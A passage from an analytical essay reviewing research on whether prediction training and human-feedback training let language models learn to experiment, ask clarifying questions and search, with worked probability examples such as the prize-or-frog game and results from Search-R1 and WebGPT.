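A harder version had ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. The agent learned to test each marked variable once and ignore the rest, even for combinations of variables it had never seen marked together.

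The agent did not have to decide what to test next based on what it had just seen in either version. A fixed sweep was enough with five variables, and with ten, the cue identified which ones to sweep. The agent was flexible mainly in how it used the results. Even so, it learned to run experiments and act on the results from an objective that never rewarded it for either, which contradicts a literal reading of premise 3.

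Imitation doesn't always work this well. Eliza Kosoy, one of the researchers behind the blicket tests, had earlier tried using it to find what kind of rule a machine follows. According to Lampinen and colleagues, plain imitation performed poorly, and a related method did somewhat better only when the experimenters forced it to explore.

### A model trained on text alone

The most relevant test for language models used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained only on next-token prediction. It played a text game in which one feature of an object, its colour, shape or texture, secretly determined the reward. In each of three experimental rounds, the model saw three identical objects, such as three striped white squares, and picked one object and a feature of it to change. Choosing the changed object, now the odd one out, brought a reward only if the changed feature was the secret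 one. In the final round, each of three objects was the odd one out in a different feature, and the model had to choose one without changing anything.

The prompt contained four complete example games. The secret feature in these games was always one of two, such as colour or shape, and in the test game it was the third, texture. The model's move was the option it gave the highest probability as the next piece of text. Each example included a short explanation after every experiment and a line of reasoning before the final choice, and the model wrote its own in the test game. The researchers chose each prompt by drawing ten candidates, trying them on 20 games with the two familiar features, and keeping the best.

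When the examples included explanations and reasoning, Chinchilla generalized to the feature that had never been the secret one. Without them, it had some success on the familiar features but did not generalize. Explanations or reasoning alone also helped, but the results were more reliable with both. When the researchers added an unexpected fourth object to the final round, the model still scored far above the 25% expected by chance.

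One control limits what we can conclude from this. In the main test, the example player always tried colour, then shape, then texture. The researchers also tried examples in which the player stopped experimenting once it had found the secret feature. Chinchilla did noticeably worse with these, and drastically worse when texture was the new feature. In that case the examples never showed the player testing texture, because it came last in the order. The model seems to have largely copied its experiments from the prompt, then drawn its own inference from a result that the examples had never included.

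That does not refute the boldest version of the argument, because the model did not choose its own informative actions and adjust them as results came in. But Chinchilla did more than recite, since it could not have learned from its training text that texture was the secret feature in this particular game.

Besides improving scores in these studies, explanations could affect which feature an agent learned to use. In another experiment, with pictures, every rewarded object was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the agents could not tell from the recordings which feature mattered. Agents that also had to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape, and those with explanations about texture chose by texture. A lot of ordinary text leaves out the reasons for the actions it describes, which can cause serious trouble for a model that imitates it.

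### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small game. One box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The prize's location, θ, is box 1 or box 2 with probability 1/2 each. An expert who knows θ opens the box with the prize every time. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not that the expert already knew where the prize was.

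Half the recordings therefore read "box 1, prize" and half read "box 2, prize". A model that predicts them perfectly gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once it has seen which box the expert opened, it gives the prize a probability of 1. Both predictions are correct, because the expert opens a box only if the prize is in it.

Now let the model play. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. Its context now contains the same words as if the expert had opened box 1. If it conditions on them as it did in training, Bayes' rule gives

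P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

where a is the box opened. The factors 1 and 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2. The model predicts the prize with certainty, and it would have done the same after picking box 2. Half the time it finds a frog.

The mistake is to treat its own choice as evidence about θ. The expert's choice depended on θ, but the model's choice did not, so it should count as an intervention and leave the probabilities for θ where they were:

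P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × P(θ = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken inference a self-delusion. The hidden variable θ is a confounder, meaning it influences both the action and the outcome. A bigger network trained on more recordings would make the same mistake, because a probability of 1 is correct for the recorded data.

Suppose a player can pay a small fee to look through a keyhole and see where the prize is. A player who gives each box a 1/2 probability of holding the prize has 1 bit of uncertainty, which looking removes. Looking also raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to 1, so it is worth any fee below half the value of the prize. But looking is worth nothing to a player who expects to win whichever box they open. The recordings add a second problem. The expert already knows where the prize is and never looks, so an imitator would give looking a probability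 of zero even if it had the odds right.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and, lacking that information, guesses "Maxwell". People who write down an author's name usually know it, so once the name is in its context, the model may treat the guess as established and defend it, even though it should have looked the paper up. The same mechanism may contribute to premature assumptions in conversation, although training on human approval could also cause them.

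### When one's own guesses outweigh the evidence

In the prize-or-frog game the first outcome exposes the mistake, but in other games even many rounds of results may not. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, in which the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The recorded expert knows which arm is best but is a little careless, pulling it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

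Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. An empty pull is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best arm (0.25) as it is if some other arm is (0.75), so the result counts against arm 3. But the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any given other one. If the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, change by a factor of

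6 × 1/3 = 2

An unrewarded pull has doubled the odds. An imitator that treats the pull as an intervention leaves out the factor of 6, so the odds fall to a third of what they were before the pull.

In the simulations, each imitator made three runs of 20 pulls. The one that conditioned on its own actions found the best arm in only one run. In another, it pulled arm 3 19 times, although it won only five times, and in the remaining run it kept returning to arm 2. The imitator that treated its actions as interventions tried more arms at first and ended up mostly on the best one in all three runs. This pattern comes from only six runs, but the arithmetic explains it.

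Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found the same behaviour over 2,000 pulls. In some settings the imitator chose an arm at random and kept repeating it, so it settled on the right arm one time in five. A slight change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could turn success into failure. The imitator did well in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, as the calculation above suggests, because a careless expert's choices are weaker evidence.

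The problem disappears when the imitator can see everything the expert knows. If someone labels the boxes, the choice of box adds no information about the prize, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The problem is also small when the hidden variable can be inferred from the observations. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) mentions a self-driving system in which a program that could see the exact layout of a scene taught another that had only a camera. This worked because the layout could be inferred from the camera image.

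This also explains why Lampinen and colleagues' agents succeeded. Their programmed expert started every episode knowing as little about the graph as the agent would. It learned about the graph only from results that the agent could also see, and it based its later choices on them. Ortega and colleagues conclude that imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions, and the explanations in the odd-one-out games supplied some of those reasons. So the two findings are compatible. Recordings can teach a model to investigate if they show someone finding out an answer they didn't know, but recordings of someone who already knew the answer teach the model to act as if it knew too.

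The web contains some text that records an investigation as it happens and some that records only the findings. A programmer's running log of a search for a bug is close to the first kind, which is more favourable for teaching a model to experiment. An encyclopaedia entry is usually the second kind, because its writer has looked everything up beforehand.

### Training that corrects the mistake

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching as a remedy. The model chooses its own action, and the episode continues from there, even if the expert would have chosen differently. The expert, who can see the hidden variable θ, then reveals the correct action, and the loss depends on the probability the model had given that action, as in next-token prediction. The model also learns to predict the results of its own actions. Because it chooses without seeing θ, it learns not to treat its choices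 as evidence about θ. In the box game, it would open the wrong box half the time, often find a frog, and learn to predict the prize with probability 1/2.

The method needs an expert present during training, and recordings can't take the expert's place. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Using the continuation from another recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was probably in a different place in that game. The problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence, and Ortega and colleagues left it open.

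Another limitation of counterfactual teaching is that the model learns to choose as the expert would on average, given the outcomes so far. This leads to good exploration with the slot machines, because every pull provides information. It doesn't with the keyhole, because the informed expert never looks through it, wherever the prize is, so the model doesn't learn to look either. The model is correctly uncertain about where the prize is, but it has no example of an action whose only use is to reduce that uncertainty.

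A model can be trained on the results of its own actions without an expert. Douglas and colleagues demonstrated this with a 15-switch padlock. The correct settings of ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the other five changed, and only the recorded experts knew the full code. A small transformer trained on those recordings predicted that the lock would open, but it often did not. After further training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero when the two agree). However, the model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Correcting a model's forecasts may be necessary for it to recognise that it lacks information, but does not necessarily teach it to gather that information.

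Reinforcement learning on outcomes also trains a model on its own actions. Training on human feedback does this only partly, since each InstructGPT episode ended after one response.

### Evidence from newer models

Developers now often train a model to imitate a better-informed copy of itself, which nearly recreates the prize-or-frog game with mathematics problems. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning model with 7 billion weights on 100 fairly hard problems. It wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including about 180 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When it had the full solution in its context, it wrote under 1,900 tokens and used about nine such words.

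The researchers then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either unaided or with the solution in view, and tested it on new problems with no solutions supplied. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Before this training | Trained on unaided answers | Trained on answers written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
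| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

Every answer in both training sets was correct. The damage occurred because the model imitated a writer who didn't need to check anything, when the model did need to. This closely resembles the case of the expert with the boxes, except that a mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it. The model lost the habit of doubting and checking its own steps, not a habit of gathering evidence from outside.

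A simpler explanation is that the model learned to write short answers, which left too little space for reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment that gives more support to the lack of expressed uncertainty as the cause. Five models each trained on 800 of their own correct answers, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed, and all five got worse on AIME 2024. The largest, with 32 billion weights, fell from 80% to 43%. The test has only 30 questions, so the largest model lost 11 and the model with the smallest drop lost two. Suppressing uncertainty probably also shortens answers, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

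The problem remained when the model wrote its own attempts but an informed copy still graded every token. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, that method lowered the 7-billion-weight model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, whereas rewarding it for correct final answers raised the score slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. A stronger teacher doesn't avoid the problem either. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) found that when a larger model taught a smaller one, showing the larger model the solution made it a less effective teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal reason. As in the keyhole problem, a student that can't see the teacher's extra information can at best match the teacher's average behaviour over everything that information might have been, even when it learns from its own attempts, and further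 training can't remove the remaining error.

Another new paper, *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026), tests whether a model uses experimental results when it has them. Xun built simulated worlds in which raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes the two negatively correlated. Small transformers learned to predict the effects of interventions in such worlds. One that had only the results of interventions on X in its context got the direction of the effect right in 41 of 50 worlds. Another, which also had passive observations, got 18 right and 19 backwards. When Xun erased the observations, it was right in seven of the nine worlds tested, so its weights did contain the ability to do better. A version with 0.93 billion weights still got 14 of 44 worlds backwards when given both kinds of evidence.

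These models didn't choose their experiments, and their worlds contained no natural language. But the result qualifies the argument of Lampinen and colleagues, who assume that a model can use the right results once they are in its context. An agent that has read a lot of correlational text before running its own test may give that text too much weight. Studies in which leading models choose their own tests, such as *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), can't isolate the effect of prediction, because those models have had further training.

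### What survives of the two premises

Premise 1 still holds as stated, since even Lampinen and colleagues' agents got no reward for obtaining new data. But prediction could teach more than correlations, because the recordings may contain other people's interventions and their results.

Premise 3 is defensible only in its weaker form, that training must reward either the ability itself or something the ability helps with. In that form, it no longer implies that a model trained on prediction cannot inquire. Knowing how investigators work helps a model predict what they will do next, so prediction can reward that knowledge indirectly. The five-variable agents are a clear enough example to refute the claim that learning from recordings rules out experimentation in principle. The evidence for language models trained only on text is less complete, since Chinchilla needed carefully chosen examples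 and mostly followed the experiments in them.

The remaining objection in premise 3 is about the kind of text models learn from. If most writers find things out before they start writing, a base model will have seen far more answers than investigations, and it will tend to write as though the investigation were already finished. This tendency should depend on the context. Given a description of a faulty machine, a base model should often continue with a check if the description reads like an engineer's running log, and more often with a diagnosis if it reads like a published repair guide. Counting the checks in each format would be an easy way to find out how much of the difficulty comes from the writers and how much from the model.

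## Whether training on human approval discourages questions

According to premise 2, training on human feedback rewards responses that please people immediately, which favours answering over asking. This is plausible because raters usually rank candidates for a model's next message before the conversation continues. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that such raters can hardly judge the value of a clarifying question, because its benefit comes later. They suspect that raters therefore prefer a complete answer based on an assumption to a clarifying question. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini were given a request containing the word "football", which means different sports in different countries, and each assumed one meaning and answered.

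### A question rated before its answer

Whether a clarifying question is rated higher than a guess can depend on when the rating happens. Suppose that a request has two readings, and that 60% of the people who send it mean the first and 40% mean the second. A model that guesses the first reading gets a rating of 1 from 60% of them and 0 from the rest, for an average of 0.6. If raters score a clarifying question immediately, they give it 0.5, because it is sensible but unfinished. If they wait until the user has replied and the model has produced what the user wanted, they give it 0.9, taking off 0.1 for the extra trouble.

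| When people give the rating | Guess | Question |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's first message | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After the user's reply and the model's result | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Training on the first row makes the model more likely to guess, and training on the second makes it more likely to ask, even though the users want the same thing in both cases.

More generally, let p be the share of users who mean the most common reading. With these numbers, one-turn rating favours a question only when p is below 0.5, while two-turn rating favours one whenever p is below 0.9. So when p is between 0.5 and 0.9, one-turn rating trains the model to answer when it should ask. It still favours a question for more ambiguous requests, such as one with five equally likely readings. When p is above 0.9, both methods rightly favour an answer.

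The example assumes that the raters know what the request meant. But raters often judge requests that someone else wrote, and InstructGPT's contractors had to infer what the user meant. A contractor who infers the first reading will give the guess full marks, so the guess's average score could be well above 0.6.

Waiting for the user's reply doesn't help if each rater only chooses the better response. The 60% whose meaning the model guessed correctly would choose the guess, because its result is worth 1 to them and the question's is worth 0.9. A reward model trained on those choices would score the guess higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though the question is better on average. Developers have to average the ratings over users with different intentions before they compare the two responses.

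The example also assumes that raters give a question 0.5 before seeing what it leads to. If they gave a sensible question 0.7, even rating one turn at a time would favour asking it in this example. Premise 2 therefore needs evidence about raters' real preferences and about trained models.

### What preference training did to questions

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared models with people in emotional support conversations, English lessons and appeals for charity, using 100 conversations of each kind. At each of the human expert's turns, a model received the conversation up to that point and wrote its own message. GPT-4 then sorted the messages into categories including clarifications and follow-ups. A clarification checks what the other person meant, as when a teacher asks a pupil, "Oh, like a head girl?" A follow-up asks for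 more about something the listener has already understood.

In the emotional-support conversations, 3.05% of the human supporters' messages were clarifications and 27.9% were follow-ups. For GPT-3.5, the figures were zero and 10.8%. In the English lessons, 0.57% of GPT-3.5's messages were clarifications, compared with 3.77% of the teachers'.

OpenAI's training is not public, so we can't tell what caused these gaps. Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested ten saved versions from each stage. Training the model to imitate example conversations had no clear effect on how well it agreed with the human experts about when to ask. But agreement fell as preference training went on, with a correlation of −0.78 for clarifications and −0.70 for follow-ups.

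This is weaker support for premise 2 than it sounds, because the preferences came from UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, and not from human raters. Agreement also doesn't measure how often the model asks for clarification. Clarifications made up 0.47% of the model's messages before preference training and 0.93% after it, and the margins of error overlap.

For a better test of the premise, Shaikh and colleagues used the 7-billion-weight versions of the Archangel models, which other researchers had trained on real human feedback. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, while PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. Cohen's kappa measures agreement and is multiplied by 100 here, so 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement.

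| Training of Llama 7B | Clarifications, % of messages | Agreement on clarifications | Follow-ups, % of messages | Agreement on follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.24 | 14.44 | 15.21 | 19.12 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 2.11 | 5.19 | 11.21 | 12.13 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 2.58 | 6.52 | 12.12 | 13.24 |

Follow-ups fell by about a quarter with DPO and a fifth with PPO, as premise 2 predicts. The frequency of clarifications barely changed. The difference between 2.24% and 2.11% is about one message in a sample of roughly 1,100 supporter messages. Agreement on when to clarify fell by more than half, but this is also based on very few cases. By a rough calculation, the model clarified at the same point as the human supporter about five times before preference training and two or three times after.

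Shaikh and colleagues also found that in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. This kind of comparison could support premise 2, but UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people. The figures also count every question in a response, including offers of further help. A more direct test would show people ambiguous requests, each with a good clarifying question and an answer based on a good guess at the meaning, and record which they chose.

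### Answers that come too early

If a model is reluctant to ask questions, it should often answer before it has enough information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One of its arithmetic problems says that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, that two melt every 15 minutes, and that he wants 60. In the split version, the user begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the numbers over the next few messages, so a model that answers the first message has to invent them.

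"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries. On average, scores fell by 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. When the same pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, the models kept about 95% of their original scores, so rewording the instructions to split them up was not the main problem. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others.

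On four of the six tasks, models usually attempted a full answer to the first message. On the other two, programming and arithmetic, the timing varied. When the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, the average score was 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Some of this difference may arise because each conversation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer. If the researchers measured timing against a conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt would always count as late, however early the model made it.

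Another comparison gives clearer evidence that early answers do harm. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the bulleted list at the start. It scored 76.6 when it went through the piecemeal conversation first and then received all the pieces again in one message. It had the same information both times, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score by about 14 points. Laban and Hayashi find that models rely too much on their previous wrong attempts. This fits the prize-or-frog game, in which an imitator treated its own guess as evidence.

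This resemblance also suggests that a model could have learned to answer early from text whose writers already knew all the facts, without any rater having preferred early answers. Laban and Hayashi did not compare models before and after training on human feedback, so their study can't separate the effect of such text from that of raters' preferences. The study is also not quite a test of asking, because the simulated user supplied another piece at each turn whether or not the model had asked for it, and a model could have done well by waiting.

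### Tests that score a question as a failure

Developers also compare models on standard tests, most of which favour questions even less than one-turn rating does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

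Most of these tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a request for clarification. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. In the two-readings example, the question that raters gave 0.5 would score 0.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

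p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2.

These tests don't usually change a model's weights directly, but developers use the scores to choose training methods and data. The tests could therefore discourage questions even if every human rater liked being asked. This makes it harder to blame training on human approval for a model's reluctance to ask. Kalai and colleagues list training on human feedback among the methods that reduce false statements.

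In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They tried a simple safeguard in which each model wrote two answers, checked whether they agreed, and abstained if they did not. With the safeguard, every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

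When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the penalties rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. A program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher.

This evidence is about admitting ignorance and only partly applies to clarifying questions, because a question, unlike "I don't know", can lead to a correct answer. Penalizing mistakes improves the score for asking relative to guessing, but a test that stops after one message still gives no credit for the answer the model could have given after the user replied.

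### Rating what the question leads to

Critics of premise 2 can accept all the points so far about one-turn rating and still argue that developers should rate something else. Zhang and colleagues did this with factual questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators had judged about 56% of these ambiguous and listed the answers to the different readings. Each listed answer represented one simulated user.

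For each request, the researchers took six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer. A second model, playing each user in turn, replied to every clarifying question, and a third model gave a final answer based on the reply. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected, and the direct answer's score was the share it satisfied immediately. Ties went to the direct answer. The researchers then trained the model on the resulting preferences with DPO. Because the method averages over users before comparing, the satisfied majority can't outvote everyone else the way it could in the two-readings example.

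The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on 1,960 test questions. A system's F1 score rises when it finds the answers that different users expected and falls when it gives wrong ones.

| System | Model messages per request | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitation only | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by a one-turn reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
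| Always asks, with questions ranked by the final answers | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, ranked by the final answers | about 1.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows, because those systems trained on the same pairs of questions and differed only in how the researchers ranked the questions in each pair. Ranking by final answers was better by about 4 to 6 points. The one-turn reward model had trained on over 3.8 million preferences but apparently learned little from them about which questions are useful. This shows only that one-turn rating is bad at choosing between questions, not that it favors answers over questions.

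The last row is closer to premise 2. Preference training on outcomes made all three systems that could choose between asking and answering ask more often. The Llama 2 system went from asking about 12% of the time to about 56%, the Llama 3 system from 40% to 57%, and the Gemma system from 43% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues did not train a matching system on one-turn choices between asking and answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much one-turn rating would have limited how often the systems asked.

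Some of the improvement may also be an artefact of the simulation. The simulated users knew the answer they were looking for, whereas a real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. On questions that annotators considered unambiguous, always asking for clarification raised the Llama 2 score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarification helps models recover correct answers in general. Hints from the simulated user would have the same effect, and they seem at least as likely an explanation when a question has only one reading.

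Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, applied the idea to everyday requests where the missing information is about the person. Someone who wants a pasta recipe may be a vegetarian, for instance. GPT-4 saw both the request and an invented personal profile, and wrote an ideal response. A smaller model, which could not see the profile, then asked questions of another model playing that person. For each request and profile, the researchers generated ten conversations and kept the one with the highest value of

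log p₀(g | t, s)

where g is the ideal response, t the request, s the conversation, and p₀ the probability given by the original model. Without a conversation, the corresponding value is log p₀(g | t), which is the same for all ten. Picking the highest score therefore means picking the conversation that told the model most about the ideal response. If a conversation makes that response four times as probable, it has supplied 2 bits of information about it.

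The researchers trained the original model on the best conversations, used the improved model to generate new ones, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the model's final responses beat the original's on 72% of tasks. Each round required about 125,000 simulated conversations, in addition to the ideal responses from GPT-4. No human approved or disapproved of any particular question, so the result doesn't show how real users would feel about being asked.

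Both methods reward questions in a setting designed for them. *CollabLLM* (2025) generalizes the approach to any message at any point in a conversation. After the model writes a message m, a simulator continues the conversation several times. The reward is the average score of the complete conversations:

reward(m) = E[R*(conversation so far, m, simulated continuation | g)]

Here g is the user's overall goal, and R* measures how well a conversation served that goal. Questions, drafts and final answers are all scored on the same scale. *CollabLLM* relates this scoring to the causal effect of an action, and the message does act as an intervention. The method has to simulate a batch of conversations for every message it evaluates, and the reward is only as good as the simulator's imitation of real people.

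These methods undermine premise 2 as a claim about human approval in general, because a user who answers a question, receives the result and then rates it highly has still expressed approval. The premise is reasonable as a description of one-turn rating, although the direct evidence is modest. Small models trained on human feedback asked fewer follow-up questions, but how often they asked for clarification hardly changed. This may help explain why a model asks less than it should, but it can't establish that training on human feedback makes a model unable to ask. The methods are also limited because they all used simulated users instead of people.

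### Questions nobody needs

Rewarding questions can instead make a model ask too many. Andukuri and colleagues warn that a model trained only to ask good questions may lose the ability to answer and just keep asking. When they trained on the questions alone, the model did become worse at answering. To prevent this, they also trained it on its own final responses. When they used GPT-4's ideal responses instead, the model learned to invent details in its answers. This was probably another case of the prize-or-frog problem, since GPT-4 had access to the whole profile, including facts that never came up in the conversation.

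Prompting can also make a model ask too many questions without teaching it when a question is useful. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary and to use follow-ups, but not to overdo it. Its follow-ups rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, about 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. Its clarifications rose from zero to 1.16%, but their agreement with the human supporters' clarifications was slightly worse than chance.

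Preferring a direct answer in a tie is one protection against this, but it worked only partly for Zhang and colleagues. Their Llama 2 system's decisions about when to ask matched the annotators' labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions with the same number of questions. Those labels are an imperfect standard, since asking about an ambiguous request is useless if the model can't answer it correctly under either interpretation. The system did better on a measure of answering directly when the request was clear and the answer correct, scoring 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random decisions.

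A tie rule also gives little weight to the user's time. In the two-readings example, the penalty for an extra turn was 0.1, so asking was better whenever fewer than 90% of users meant the same thing. For a user in a hurry, the penalty might be 0.5. Asking would then score only 0.5, so the model should guess even if users split 60/40 between the two readings. The score in *STaR-GATE* includes no such penalty, so a question that adds even a little information looks worthwhile. A simulated user who never gets impatient can't correct that, but real users could if developers asked them to rate the whole conversation, including any questions they would rather not have had to answer.

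## What changes in training or design would reward inquiry

Training can favour any action that brings useful information, including a web search or an experiment, if the reward comes only after the model has acted, seen the result and used it. Rating a clarifying question by the conversation that follows it is one example of this approach.

In the prize-or-frog game, the imitator never learned to look through the keyhole because the recorded expert never did. Suppose instead that the model plays its own games. It looks in 10% of them and opens a box at random in the rest, so it wins whenever it looks and half the time when it doesn't. The developers keep only the games it won and train it to imitate those. The odds of looking were 1 to 9 across all the games, but they are 2 to 9 among the games kept, because half of the games without a look were lost and discarded. If the model picks up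 the new odds and plays again, each round doubles them, and after four rounds it looks in 64% of its games.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes pushes in the same direction. If the prize is worth 1 and the model looks with probability q, its expected reward is

J(q) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 + q/2

so a change in the weights that makes looking more likely also raises the reward. A fee for looking changes the sum. With a fee of 0.6, looking is worth only 0.4 and guessing is worth 0.5, so the model should guess. Keeping every won game would still teach it to look, because that method ignores the fee.

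The model also has to look occasionally before training starts. If it never does, there are no games with a look to keep, and doubling its odds of looking leaves them at zero.

### Learning to search from right and wrong answers

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning on outcomes to factual questions. Suppose the question is when the architect of a small-town library was born. The model is prompted to reason first, then to write a search query if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and otherwise to answer. When the model writes the marker that ends a query, the harness runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the context. If these name the architect but don't give a birth date, the model can search again for the name. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its limit on actions. If the model writes neither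 a query nor an answer, the harness inserts a line, written as if by the model, saying that its action was not correct and that it will rethink.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the stored one, and 0 otherwise. A model that finds the date in two searches gets the same reward as one that guesses it correctly. But over many tries, attempts that include useful searches succeed more often, so training makes such searches more likely, as in the keyhole example.

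When a model is trained to search, the record of each attempt mixes text that the model wrote with passages that the search program returned. Jin and colleagues left the passages out of the training calculation so that a successful attempt would not also train the model to write Wikipedia text itself. The larger of their two models averaged 43.1% correct over seven tests when the passages were left out, compared with 34.3% when they were included.

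The table compares versions of that model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, on the same seven tests. Fixed retrieval is the rule that copies the user's question into the search program.

| Method | Who writes the queries | Reinforcement learning | Average % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No search | No | 18.1 |
| Prompting the model to search | Model | No | 20.6 |
| Fixed retrieval | Rule | No | 30.4 |
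| Training without search | No search | Yes | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | Model | Yes | 43.1 |

Before training, the model wrote its own queries and did worse than the fixed rule, but after training it did much better. Training without search used the same questions and also rewarded correct answers, so rewarding correct answers is not enough if the model cannot look anything up.

The comparison lacks a model with fixed retrieval that was also trained by reinforcement learning. Such a model might improve a lot just by getting better at reading the passages. Results on individual tests give some reason to think the model's own queries matter too. On MuSiQue, whose questions require connecting several facts, fixed retrieval scored 5.8% and Search-R1 scored 19.6%. A single query copied from the question often misses the second fact, because the words needed to find it appear only in the first result.

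Model size also seems to matter. A base model with 3 billion weights, trained in the same way, scored 4.9% on MuSiQue, while a model of that size using fixed retrieval scored 4.7%. The trained model improved on simpler questions but apparently did not learn to follow one search with another.

OpenAI had trained a model to search the web several years earlier, with rewards that then came from people. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote in *WebGPT*. A model trained only on ordinary text couldn't use the browser because it hadn't learned the commands, so they recorded about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with it and trained the model to imitate them. These people were presumably looking up things they didn't know, so the recordings could teach a model to investigate.

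People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers with quoted references, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The best system generated 64 answers, browsing separately for each, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning helped less than this selection. Raters preferred the resulting model to the one that only imitated people 58% of the time, compared with 68% for picking the best of 64 answers.

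The reward in WebGPT was still human approval, but it came after the browsing, so a search that led to a better-supported answer could raise the score. This counts against premise 2 in the same way as rating a whole conversation does.

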